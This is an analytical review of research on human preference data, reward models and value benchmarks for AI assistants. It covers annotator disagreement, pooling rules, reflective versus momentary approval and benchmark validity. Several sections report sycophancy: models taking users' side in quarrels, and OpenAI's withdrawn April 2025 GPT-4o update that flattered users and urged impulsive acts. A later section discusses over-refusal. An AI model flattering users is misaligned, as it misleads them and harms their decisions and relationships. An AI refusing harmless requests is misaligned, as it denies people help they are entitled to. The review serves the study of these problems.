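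Zhang and colleagues gave people the same requests and wrote answers to differ in values, such as secular versus traditional outlooks. In every country, people's choices spread across the whole range. This is better evidence of different values, although some of the spread must be noise. Each person's score on each of the two dimensions studied was an average of only about seven choices, if the requests were evenly divided between the dimensions, and of fewer once the team excluded choices of a default answer.

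The DICES conversations show how large a difference between groups of raters can be. In one, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully that it will be there when they return. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 70% of 23 Black raters but 36% of 25 White raters called this unsafe. They chose the conversation as an illustration, so the gap isn't typical, and it doesn't show why the groups differed. Some White raters may have missed the reference to racist murders, while others may have understood it and thought the reply harmless.

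DICES also included verdicts from specialists who write safety guidelines for Google. These differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of the 350 conversations, and in nearly all of these the specialist said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". The crowd may have overlooked dangers, or the specialists may have applied a stricter policy that the public doesn't share. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to distinguish sincere disagreement from mistakes and poor task design.

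PluriHarms partly shows how much of the variation in ratings comes from the item, the person's group and the individual. Li and colleagues found that features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27% of the variation in harm ratings. Traits of the annotators, such as education, politics and experience of abuse online, explained 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits.

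People may still differ a lot, because neither figure includes disagreement between people with similar backgrounds, such as two graduates of the same age and politics. The shares also depend on the choice of requests. The team selected requests ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, so the requests were bound to differ a lot. With only borderline requests, differences between requests would probably explain less, and differences between people more.

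Two other studies also suggest that demographic groups are a poor guide to individual opinions. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that annotators' gender had no significant effect on how they labelled tweets once its statistical model allowed for differences between individual annotators and between tweets. *Who and What?* (2026) divided the annotators of D3CODE, a dataset of judgments about offensive language, into two halves and looked for effects that appeared in both. The only characteristic that had an effect by itself in both halves was a moral attitude, concern about care and harm, measured by a questionnaire. About 40% of the effects the analysis retained involved a combination of who the annotator was and which words the text contained.

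A developer who recruits equal numbers of men and women, or of young and old people, may still miss much of the range of opinion. Asking annotators directly about their moral attitudes would help, as would having many people judge the same items.

### Keeping the reasons people disagree

In *CoVal*, OpenAI researchers Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tried to record why people disagree as well as how they choose. They recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries and showed each up to 20 invented requests on sensitive subjects. Participants ranked four answers to each request, then rated six criteria from −10 (an answer should avoid this) to 10 (an answer should do this). They could also add their own criteria.

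The team released the results in two versions. The full version keeps about 15 criteria per request, including those that conflict. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the assistant should leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is that it should explain the Islamic context. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria. For this request, they are a neutral tone, cited evidence, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. The core version omits the criterion about Islamic context.

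Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants. They tested the core and full versions by asking 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. Individuals ranked the answer that scored higher on the criteria above the lower-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs, and the core version did as well as the full one.

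This result is weak evidence that removing the conflicts lost nothing important, because the test could hardly have detected such a loss. Every new answer was either the crowd's earlier favourite or a rewritten version of it, so none was written to suit people who had disagreed with the crowd. Matching the crowd's average ranking also gives no credit for representing a minority. The full version is therefore better evidence about what people value. The core version may be more useful to a developer who has to write one answer, as long as they don't present it as everybody's view.

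### What pooling does to a disagreement

Suppose that out of 100 people, 55 slightly prefer A to B, by 1 point on some scale of preference strength, and 45 strongly prefer B, by 10 points. If annotators only choose between the two, A wins by 55 to 45, and a reward model trained on those choices would score A about 0.2 higher than B. Adding up the strengths instead gives A 55 points and B 450.

With more than two answers, pooling annotators' preferences can amount to a Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an answer one point for every answer they rank below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that a reward model ranks answers this way when its training ignores hidden differences between annotators.

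Suppose 55 annotators rank A above B and B above C, while 45 rank B above C and C above A.

| Answer | Points from the 55 | Points from the 45 | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| B | 55 | 90 | 145 |
| C | 0 | 45 | 45 |

Most annotators prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C, but B has the highest Borda count. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices scores B about 0.5 points above A, and so predicts that annotators will pick B over A 63% of the time, when only 45% do.

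The model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the total number of comparisons each answer wins. When the model fits the data as closely as possible, the total number of wins it predicts for each answer equals the actual total. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every other answer, so it must also have more wins in total. This result assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often and that the scores can take any value. Real training data meets these conditions only roughly.

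A Borda count is an unreliable way to take account of strong feelings, because it counts how many answers lie between A and B, and that depends on which answers the developer put on the form. B wins here partly because the 45 put A last. If C had been an answer that everybody ranked last, A would have won by 155 to 145, even if nobody had changed their mind about A and B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A developer who sees a wide range knows that people may disagree about the answer, but still has to decide which answer the assistant should give.

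Adding up strengths of preference seems fairer to people who care strongly, but it requires comparing strength between people. Suppose the 45% tend to use bigger numbers than everyone else, and each of their points means only a tenth as much. Their preference is then as weak as the majority's, and A wins by 55 to 45. Everyone would make the same choices whether the 45% cared more or just used bigger numbers. Kirk and colleagues collected ratings on a slider partly to capture strength of preference, but they accept that such ratings are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

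A common way to make annotators' ratings comparable is to rescale them so that each person's least favourite answer gets 0 and their favourite gets 1. This stops people from gaining influence by using extreme numbers, but it treats someone who hardly cares as if they cared as much as someone whose life depends on the answer. Asking what people would pay to get their way can also mismeasure how much they care, because a rich person can offer more for something that matters less to them.

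The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation can test whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. Harsanyi thought that people could make such comparisons by imagining having another person's circumstances and tastes. Harsanyi's view is more plausible than Robbins's in extreme cases, since few people doubt that a broken leg is worse for one person than a dull film is for another. But two annotators' ratings of a paragraph rarely differ so clearly, and any rule for adding them up includes a judgment about how much each annotator's feelings count.

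A higher average can also hide worse results for some people. In simulations with PRISM, models chosen by groups of 100 White Americans seemed to suit the American sample better on average than models chosen by representative groups of 100, but to suit non-White participants worse.

### Finding the source of a disagreement

To find out why the annotators split 60 to 40 over the heart failure answers, researchers could first ask the same people again. With that split, two annotators picked at random disagree 48% of the time. If people contradict their own earlier choices just as often, the data contains no evidence of stable differences between them. If they do so only 5% of the time, most of the disagreement reflects stable differences.

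Stable disagreement can still come from mistaken beliefs or different readings of the question. Researchers could give a random half of the annotators accurate information about the disease and see whether that half disagrees less. They could also ask some annotators which answer is more informative and others which is kinder. If nearly everyone says that A is more informative and B is kinder, the original question was ambiguous.

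Annotators who agree once the question is clarified may still differ in their values. Some may have read "helpful" as "kind" because they believe an assistant owes kindness to someone who has just had bad news. They can agree that A is more informative and still think the assistant should give B. Researchers therefore also need to ask which answer the assistant should give, and why. If informed people who understand that question still split 60 to 40, and their reasons match their choices, that is good evidence that their values differ.

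## Does momentary approval match what people value on reflection?

Nadia skipped her oldest friend's birthday dinner because she was tired, and the friend has stopped answering her messages. She asks an assistant whether she did anything wrong. It could tell her that she was right to look after herself, or it could say that the friend had reason to be hurt and suggest an apology. Nadia would give the first answer a thumbs-up tonight, but in a month, if the friendship is over, she might wish she had read the second.

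A user might give the same thumbs-up every time somebody asked her one evening, and most other users might agree with her. Her rating would then pass checks on consistency and agreement, even though she would later reject it.

### Preferences as evidence of what is good for someone

Economists who evaluate policies often measure welfare by how far people get what they prefer. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, object that people don't always aim at their own benefit, and that false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them. They conclude that welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, says that welfare is not even the satisfaction of informed and rational preferences.

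They still think economists can use preferences as evidence. If people are well informed, judge competently and aim at their own good, what they prefer is a fair sign of what will benefit them. This evidential view doesn't require a theory of well-being, since a preference can be a sign of someone's good whether that good is pleasure, achievement or something else. It also implies, as Hausman (2012) argues in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, that there is little reason to satisfy preferences where they are not good evidence of welfare.

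The three conditions apply differently to a paid annotator, to Nadia that evening and to Nadia a month later.

| Condition | Paid annotator | Nadia that evening | Nadia a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | Sees two texts, but not the friend or what happens next | Knows her own side of the quarrel | Knows how the friend reacted, but not what the other answer would have led to |
| Judges competently | Has a few minutes for a stranger's quarrel | Is upset and hopes to hear that she was right | Is calmer, but may want something to blame |
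| Aims at her own good | Follows the developer's instructions about somebody else | Probably, though she may only want comfort | Probably |

Annotators don't meet the third condition because their job is to judge responses on someone else's behalf. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, had to work out what the writer of each request wanted. The usual reason for trusting preferences, that people know their own interests, therefore doesn't apply. Annotators' choices can still be good evidence of what benefits the user, but only as far as they understand that user's needs.

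Users who rate their own conversations meet the third condition more often, and for some requests they meet all three. Someone who asks for a politer version of an email can see at once whether it is what they needed. Advice about a quarrel, an illness or a job is harder to judge right away, because much of its value depends on what happens afterwards.

Sarch (2015) objects that Hausman and McPherson's argument is incomplete until someone shows that self-interested preferences are reliable enough as evidence of well-being. For advice from AI systems, experiments on flattery provide some of the missing evidence.

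### What flattering answers do to people

Researchers call an assistant sycophantic when it agrees with users or flatters them too much. Early studies mostly measured agreement with users' stated opinions. In 2023, for instance, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analyzed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied a broader kind of sycophancy, in which the assistant approves of the user's actions or character. If a user thinks they behaved badly and the assistant replies "You did what's right for you", it both contradicts and flatters them.

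The team first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. It chose only posts where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average. These tests date from March to August 2025, so they don't show how newer models behave.

Two experiments then examined the effect on people. In the first, 804 participants imagined that they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either approved of their conduct or criticised it. In the second, 800 participants each discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues,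 2026) includes a third experiment, with 801 participants.

| Flattering compared with critical replies | Imagined quarrel | Imagined quarrel, with the source described as human or AI | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far people thought they were in the right (1 to 7) | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends (1 to 7) | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

People also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. Those who discussed their own quarrels with the flattering version trusted it more and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. In messages to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. Telling people that a reply came from an AI system made them trust it less but didn't significantly reduce its effect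 on their judgment of the quarrel.

These results are good evidence that people rate approval above criticism and that approval changes what they intend to do, but weaker evidence that flattery left people worse off. The forum's verdict provides an outside standard for the imagined quarrels. For the real ones, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and the critical version condemned them anyway. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because, they explain, people often read neutral replies as approval. Without one, we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much came from criticism making them less sure.

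The participants also gave their ratings right after reading or chatting, before they could see how apologizing or not apologizing had turned out. The experiments therefore compare participants' momentary approval with other people's view of the quarrel, not with their own later view.

One finding suggests that the approval might not last. Participants called the flattering version "objective", "fair" or "honest" even when it merely repeated their own views, and in the first two experiments they mentioned objectivity about as often for the flattering version as for the critical one. If they wanted an impartial opinion and thought they had received one, their approval rested on a false belief, and the first of Hausman and McPherson's conditions was not met. After collecting the ratings from the real quarrels, the researchers told participants that the model's stance had been assigned in advance.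 Asking for a second rating at that point would be an easy way to find out whether participants still approve once they know this.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The release began on 24 April, and by 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, a process that took about a day.

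User ratings influenced both the update's training and the decision to release it. The company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. It says such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. The model did well on the company's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

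The trial with users was a weak check on the training because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings. If people approve of flattery in the moment, the same error affects both the training and the trial. The expert testers used a different method, so their doubts deserved more weight than their number suggests.

OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed. The company calls the account an early assessment, describes several changes that may have mattered only in combination, and gives no results from a version trained without the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI was also monitoring user feedback, among other things, when it discovered the problem. This could mean that people's approval faded over a weekend, or that many users in the wider public had disliked the flattery from the start.

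In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That might help, depending on how it measures satisfaction. Counting how often people return would not be enough, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were also more willing to return to the flattering version.

### What the choices in preference datasets favour

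Flattery is one of many features that can win an annotator's approval, and testing for specific features misses any that researchers didn't think of. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find such features without listing them in advance. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other for each pair of answers. A neural network learned 32 recurring kinds of difference, with about four applying to each pair. A language model described each difference in words, such as "uses emojis". A statistical model then estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after accounting for answer length.

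The team applied this to seven datasets after removing most questions with a single correct answer, such as mathematics problems. These are some of the results for three of the datasets.

| Dataset | Feature of an answer | Change in its chance of winning, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
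| The same | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| The same | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Community Alignment, the survey data of Zhang and colleagues | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |

Annotators in Anthropic's project favoured deflecting unethical requests, while LMArena's voters favoured answers that complied. The two groups may have different values, but their tasks also differed. Anthropic asked its annotators to judge harm in part of the data. LMArena's voters judge answers to their own requests, and are likely to be annoyed by a refusal. Someone could vote against a refusal and still think, on reflection, that an assistant should refuse such requests from strangers.

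The participants probably disliked mentions of sustainability because they were off topic, rather than because they cared little about the environment. Movva and colleagues read the answers and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what people had asked, and 75% of the participants placed themselves on the left or in the centre politically. A reward model could still learn to give lower scores to any mention of the environment, including in answers to people who had asked about it.

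The team's features are correlated with people's choices but may not be the reason for them. They also leave a good deal unexplained, since in predicting choices they achieved on average about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over chance. The team then looked at explanations that some annotators had written for their choices. In 60% of cases, the explanation matched at least one of the features the method had found in that pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen features that weren't active in the pair. The method therefore captures some of what annotators had in mind, or at least some of what they said they did.

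In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared the scores of a small public reward model from the OpenAssistant project before and after training that included Anthropic's 160,800 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for 19 features. Before this training, a harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one that was otherwise labelled the same. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The advantage of eloquent texts fell from 1.40 points to 0.81.

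After training, the reward model gave the higher score to the answer that the annotator had rejected in 26% of the pairs. Among pairs where the reward model disagreed with the annotator both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice only 34% of the time, compared with 86% among pairs where the reward model agreed both times. These figures exclude pairs where GPT-4 Turbo saw no difference. Some of the disputed human choices may have been slips that the annotators would have corrected on a second look, in which case the reward model's scores were closer to what they value. The reward model and GPT-4 Turbo could also share a bias. Showing the disputed pairs to annotators again, with time to think, would help to distinguish these explanations.

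A further test points to a fault in the reward model. Revel and colleagues had another language model rewrite about 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model then matched the human choice on 71% of pairs, down from 74%. When the rewriting made the preferred answer less cheerful, the odds of a new mismatch rose by about 13%. The effect is small, but a measure of how helpful or harmless advice is shouldn't change when only the tone does.

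### The Deep Value Benchmark

An annotator who rejects a long, cruel joke may object to its cruelty or its length, and the choice alone doesn't show which. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would carry over a value or a surface feature to new cases.

Each model was given 5, 20 or 40 choices that an imaginary user had made between two AI agents. The user always picked an agent with one value and one surface feature over an agent with a different value and the opposite feature. For example, the user might always prefer an agent that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. The model then had to predict the user's choice when the features were swapped, so that the agent that avoids harm wrote informally and the agent that promotes justice wrote formally. Predicting that the user would still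 choose the agent that avoids harm meant going by value rather than style.

The values came from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. The team generated possible surface features with GPT-4o and kept 20 that crowdworkers rated as shallow, neutral and widely applicable.

Two further studies tested whether people understood the written options as intended. In one, participants learned which of two values a user cared about more and predicted the user's choice. In 91% of 200 trials, they picked the option written to express that value. In the other, participants matched options to the combinations of value and feature they were meant to have, and were correct in 98% of 210 trials.

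Nine models followed the value in 30% of cases on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. Every model scored below 50%, and showing them more of the user's choices made almost no difference. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

The main result doesn't show that the models were wrong, because the user's choices supported both explanations equally and some people do care about formal language. The checks with people don't provide a baseline for the models either, because the researchers told participants the values instead of asking them to infer the values from a list of choices. People given the models' task might also have relied on style.

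In a more telling follow-up experiment, Ashkinaze and colleagues removed the ambiguity by explicitly telling the models to go by the deeper value, but the rate at which they did so rose only to 33%. The models did well when told which values the options expressed, so they seem to have had trouble inferring the value from the choices. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%, apparently because their reasoning focused on the surface features.

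The experiment doesn't show how much this matters in training. The models read the examples in a prompt and learned nothing permanently, whereas a reward model learns from a large dataset in which values and surface features go together only some of the time. The nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, are also no longer current.

### Why a good proxy can fail in training

A score that is a good guide to an assistant's current answers can become a bad one after the assistant is trained on it. Developers use the score to select answers, and those that score highly can include some that the score overrates. The more strongly developers select for high scores, the more overrated answers they may get.

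For a simple example, imagine that an assistant can write three kinds of answer to people in Nadia's position.

| Kind of answer | Share of the assistant's answers | Worth to the user on reflection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Honest and useful | 49% | 6 | 6 |
| Extravagant flattery | 1% | 1 | 9 |

The score is exactly right for 99% of answers, and it correctly ranks 96% of randomly chosen pairs of answers that differ in worth. Anyone who validated it on the assistant's ordinary answers would be impressed.

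Now let the assistant write several answers to each request and give the user the one with the highest score.

| Answers written per request | Average score of the chosen answer | Average worth | Chance that it is flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1% |
| 4 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 4% |
| 100 | 7.9 | 2.8 | 63% |
| 500 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 99% |

Choosing the highest-scoring of four answers helps users because it mostly replaces vague answers with useful ones. With 100 answers to choose from, at least one is usually flattery, and that one gets the highest score. The score keeps rising while the answers get worse, so a developer who watched only the score would miss the decline. RLHF has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring answers more common, though it doesn't normally pick from a fixed batch.

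Selection doesn't always do this much damage. If the errors in a score are unrelated to an answer's worth, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, then on average half of the chosen answer's lead in score is error and half is real. Harder selection therefore still improves the answers, but by less than the score rises. The danger is greatest when the largest errors are on answers that are rare before training, because a check on ordinary answers will hardly ever include them.

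Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton demonstrated this pattern at OpenAI in 2022. They used a large reward model to stand in for people, because collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimized outputs more strongly for a smaller model's score, that score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. The experiment shows how one score can fail as a guide to another, but the large model was only a proxy for what people want.

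Movva and colleagues give a more recent example of a score that was a bad guide from the start. They trained a reward model on LMArena's votes and tested it on safety questions, where it had to pick the best of several answers. It succeeded 8.9% of the time, worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Reversing the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest raised its accuracy to 46.2%, without a clear loss on the other tests. The reversal also replaced the voters' judgment with the researchers'. That may well be justified, but the justification has to come from something other than the votes.

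A developer who wants to rely on a score after training therefore has to validate it again on the trained assistant's answers, using a method that doesn't share the score's likely errors. The penalty for moving away from the starting model helps by limiting how strongly training selects for high scores, but it doesn't correct errors in the score.

### Are reflective judgments any better?

Defenders of immediate ratings can reply that a judgment made on reflection is also just an answer to a question, and can be unreliable too. Nadia might misremember what the assistant said, or blame its advice even if her friend left for reasons unrelated to the dinner. In a serious interview, people may say they value honest criticism because saying so sounds mature, and then continue to avoid it.

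Reflection also has no fixed end point. Voorhoeve points out that people care about which preferences they have and can change their minds about which are good to have. Someone who has spent a year with a flattering assistant may come to believe, after careful thought, that friends who criticise them are bad friends. Their later judgment would then endorse the flattery partly because the flattery had shaped that judgment.

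Sometimes the immediate judgment is the better one. A joke is good if it makes people laugh when they hear it. A person who can't sleep after a funeral may need comfort at that moment, and what they think of the wording of that comfort a month later hardly matters.

These points show that a later judgment isn't automatically correct, but not that the two kinds of judgment are equally good. On the evidential view, a judgment deserves more weight when the person knows more and is in a better state to judge, and researchers can check both. They can find out whether Nadia knew why her friend was angry, whether she remembers the answer, and whether she gives the same view to an interviewer she doesn't want to impress. If nothing relevant has changed except that Nadia has forgotten the details, her first rating is the better evidence.

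### Ratings after time, information and consequences

Researchers could test how far immediate approval departs from people's considered judgment by randomly giving users who ask for personal advice a flattering, balanced or critical answer. Users would rate the answer immediately, then again a month later with the text in front of them. Before the second rating, a random half would learn something relevant, such as how the other person in a quarrel they had asked about saw it, or that the researchers had chosen the answer's stance in advance.

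Another group would rate the answers again after a day or two without new information, to measure ordinary inconsistency, which should affect all three kinds of answer about equally. If ratings of flattery fall much more than ratings of balanced advice, users overrated flattery at first by their own standards. If this larger fall occurs only among people who received the new information, their first ratings probably reflected a false belief rather than a passing mood.

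Consequences are harder to use because good advice sometimes turns out badly, so a single ruined friendship is little evidence that the advice was bad. With random assignment, researchers can compare average outcomes across many people, such as whether they are still in touch with the other person and whether they are glad of it. The researchers would also have to follow up with people who stop replying, since those hurt most by the advice may be the least willing to talk about it.

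If users still rate flattery above balanced advice after seeing the consequences and learning how the researchers chose the answer, critics could no longer say that flattery goes against what users value on reflection. They could still say that it is bad for people, or unfair to the friend who is owed an apology.

A developer could then test whether the difference matters for training. They would train one reward model on the immediate ratings and another on the later ratings of the same answers. New users would receive advice from assistants trained with each reward model and judge it after a month. Later ratings cost more and take longer to collect, but a small number might show which kinds of requests need them. Immediate ratings are probably sufficient for simple requests, such as making an email more polite.

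## Do value benchmarks measure what they are named after?

BBQ, a widely used benchmark of social bias, includes a question that says Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype about men, or it may have failed to recognize that the information is missing. BBQ marks the answer wrong in either case, although only the first mistake is a sign of bias.

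People would probably all agree about the right answer, and the claim that a high score shows fairness could still be false.

### How researchers justify their benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence that researchers offer for such claims. Of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, 2,189 mentioned both benchmarks and language models in their titles or abstracts. GPT-4o mini screened out papers that clearly didn't fit, which left 522. Twenty-nine specialists read these, kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a set of questions about each.

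Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of these definitions contested. About 59% of the benchmarks therefore had either a contested definition or none. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem, and the review gives "harmlessness" as an example.

Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity. This count is generous because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a benchmark with 200 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so another model that scores 84% may be no better.

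The review's reliability was moderate. A second specialist read 46 of the papers, and the average kappa across the questions was 0.524. This version of kappa assumes that chance would pick every option equally often, so on a yes-or-no question, 0.524 means that the two reviewers agreed 76% of the time. The 16.0% figure for statistical tests is probably more reliable than the 47.8% figure for contested definitions, because the presence of a test is easier to check.

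The reviewed papers end in 2024, and only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment. The review also leaves out tests that companies released without peer review. It is still good evidence that researchers in those years often named a benchmark after a concept without checking that the benchmark measured it. An unchecked benchmark can still measure its concept, and finding out whether it does requires looking at the scores.

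### Do benchmarks of the same concept agree?

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) reports results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities such as reasoning and 39 of safety. It groups the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured, such as "bias" or "refusal" (how reliably a model declines harmful requests).

The team then dropped eight benchmarks because it didn't trust how they ranked the models. On four of these, the best models scored barely higher than middling ones. On the other four, scores depended on whether a model used the expected answer format. One of those four required one-word replies, although 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

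The analysis of the remaining 48 adapts Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix to test whether benchmarks of the same concept rank the models more similarly than benchmarks of different concepts, as they should. Few if any benchmarks have been validated, so the team had no trusted standard and compared all of them with one another.

Benchmarks of the same capability mostly agreed, but benchmarks of the same safety concept often didn't, and their correlations were 0.29 lower on average. Many pairs of bias benchmarks had correlations near or below zero, as did many pairs for refusal and for detecting unsafe text. A company could therefore make its assistant look more or less fair than a competitor's by choosing a different bias benchmark. Newer models have this problem too. The gap between capability and safety correlations was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and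 0.38 among later ones.

Desai and colleagues also looked at answers to individual questions. They used a standard model from educational testing, in which each AI system has a level of some trait, θ, and each question has a difficulty, b:

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

This formula is the same as the reward model's, except that the system's trait and the question's difficulty replace the two answers' scores. For each pair of benchmarks, the team fitted the formula once with one trait per system and once with two, one for each benchmark. It then compared how well the two versions predicted answers left out of the fitting. If both benchmarks measure the same thing, the second trait should improve the predictions very little.

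The table shows how much the second trait improved prediction, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from a second trait |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Ethics and a capability | 0.012 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Over-refusal benchmarks test whether a model wrongly declines harmless requests. Researchers created them because a model can get a perfect score on a refusal benchmark by refusing everything. The two kinds of benchmark seem to measure different things, because models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42. If a company reports a higher refusal score without an over-refusal score, its assistant may just be refusing more requests of every kind, including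 harmless ones.

### Does the format matter more than the concept?

Two benchmarks may agree because they ask questions in the same way. Several bias benchmarks give separate scores for race and gender. If they all measured gender bias as a single property, a model's gender scores should match across them. Desai and colleagues found that scores for different groups on the same benchmark agreed much more closely than scores for the same group on different benchmarks, with an average correlation 0.72 higher.

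The team also compared the effects of format and concept across benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that must match a fixed solution, and free answers scored by another language model. Sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the team distinguished only between benchmarks scored by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to about zero.

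The second comparison is weaker evidence than the first because it barely separates format from concept. All the benchmarks scored by a language model were refusal benchmarks, and only one refusal benchmark, the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, used another format. Much of the apparent effect of format could be a difference between refusing requests and solving problems. The SG-Bench test does suggest that format matters, since its ranking of the models was closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of the other refusal tests, perhaps because picking the safer of two options is a different skill from declining a request.

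### Bias or reasoning?

BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because, of the bias benchmarks studied, OpenAI reported only BBQ accuracy when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, as did Anthropic for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

Suppose two models each correctly answer 80 of 100 questions like the one about Maria and John. Nineteen of the first model's 20 errors follow a stereotype. Ten of the second model's errors follow a stereotype and ten go against it. Both models have an accuracy of 80%, but only the first shows a clear bias. BBQ has a separate bias score that takes the direction of the answers into account, but developers report it less often than accuracy.

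A model that gets every question right hasn't relied on a stereotype, at least in its final answers. Accuracy is least informative about models that make many mistakes, because it doesn't distinguish prejudice from poor reading.

The fairness test in DecodingTrust has models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education, race and gender, then checks whether they predict high incomes equally often for different groups. A model that knows more about real inequality may predict larger differences and so look less fair. Scores on the test correlated negatively with scores on knowledge benchmarks, and this correlation was stronger than the one with other bias benchmarks. The correlations can't show whether an accurate prediction about an unequal society is unfair, because that depends on what fairness means.

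### General ability and concepts with several parts

Models that are good at one task tend to be good at others, so general ability could explain many of these correlations. Ren, Basart and colleagues had already raised this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024). They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and calculated the weighted sum that best separated the models. They treated this sum, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, as a measure of general ability and correlated it with scores on safety benchmarks.

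Two of these benchmarks supposedly measured alignment with human preferences. Scores on MT-Bench, which uses a language model to judge conversations, had a correlation of 0.79 with general ability, and scores on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) had a correlation of 0.62. The average correlation among the capability benchmarks was 0.68, so the two alignment benchmarks tracked general ability about as closely as the capability benchmarks tracked one another. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

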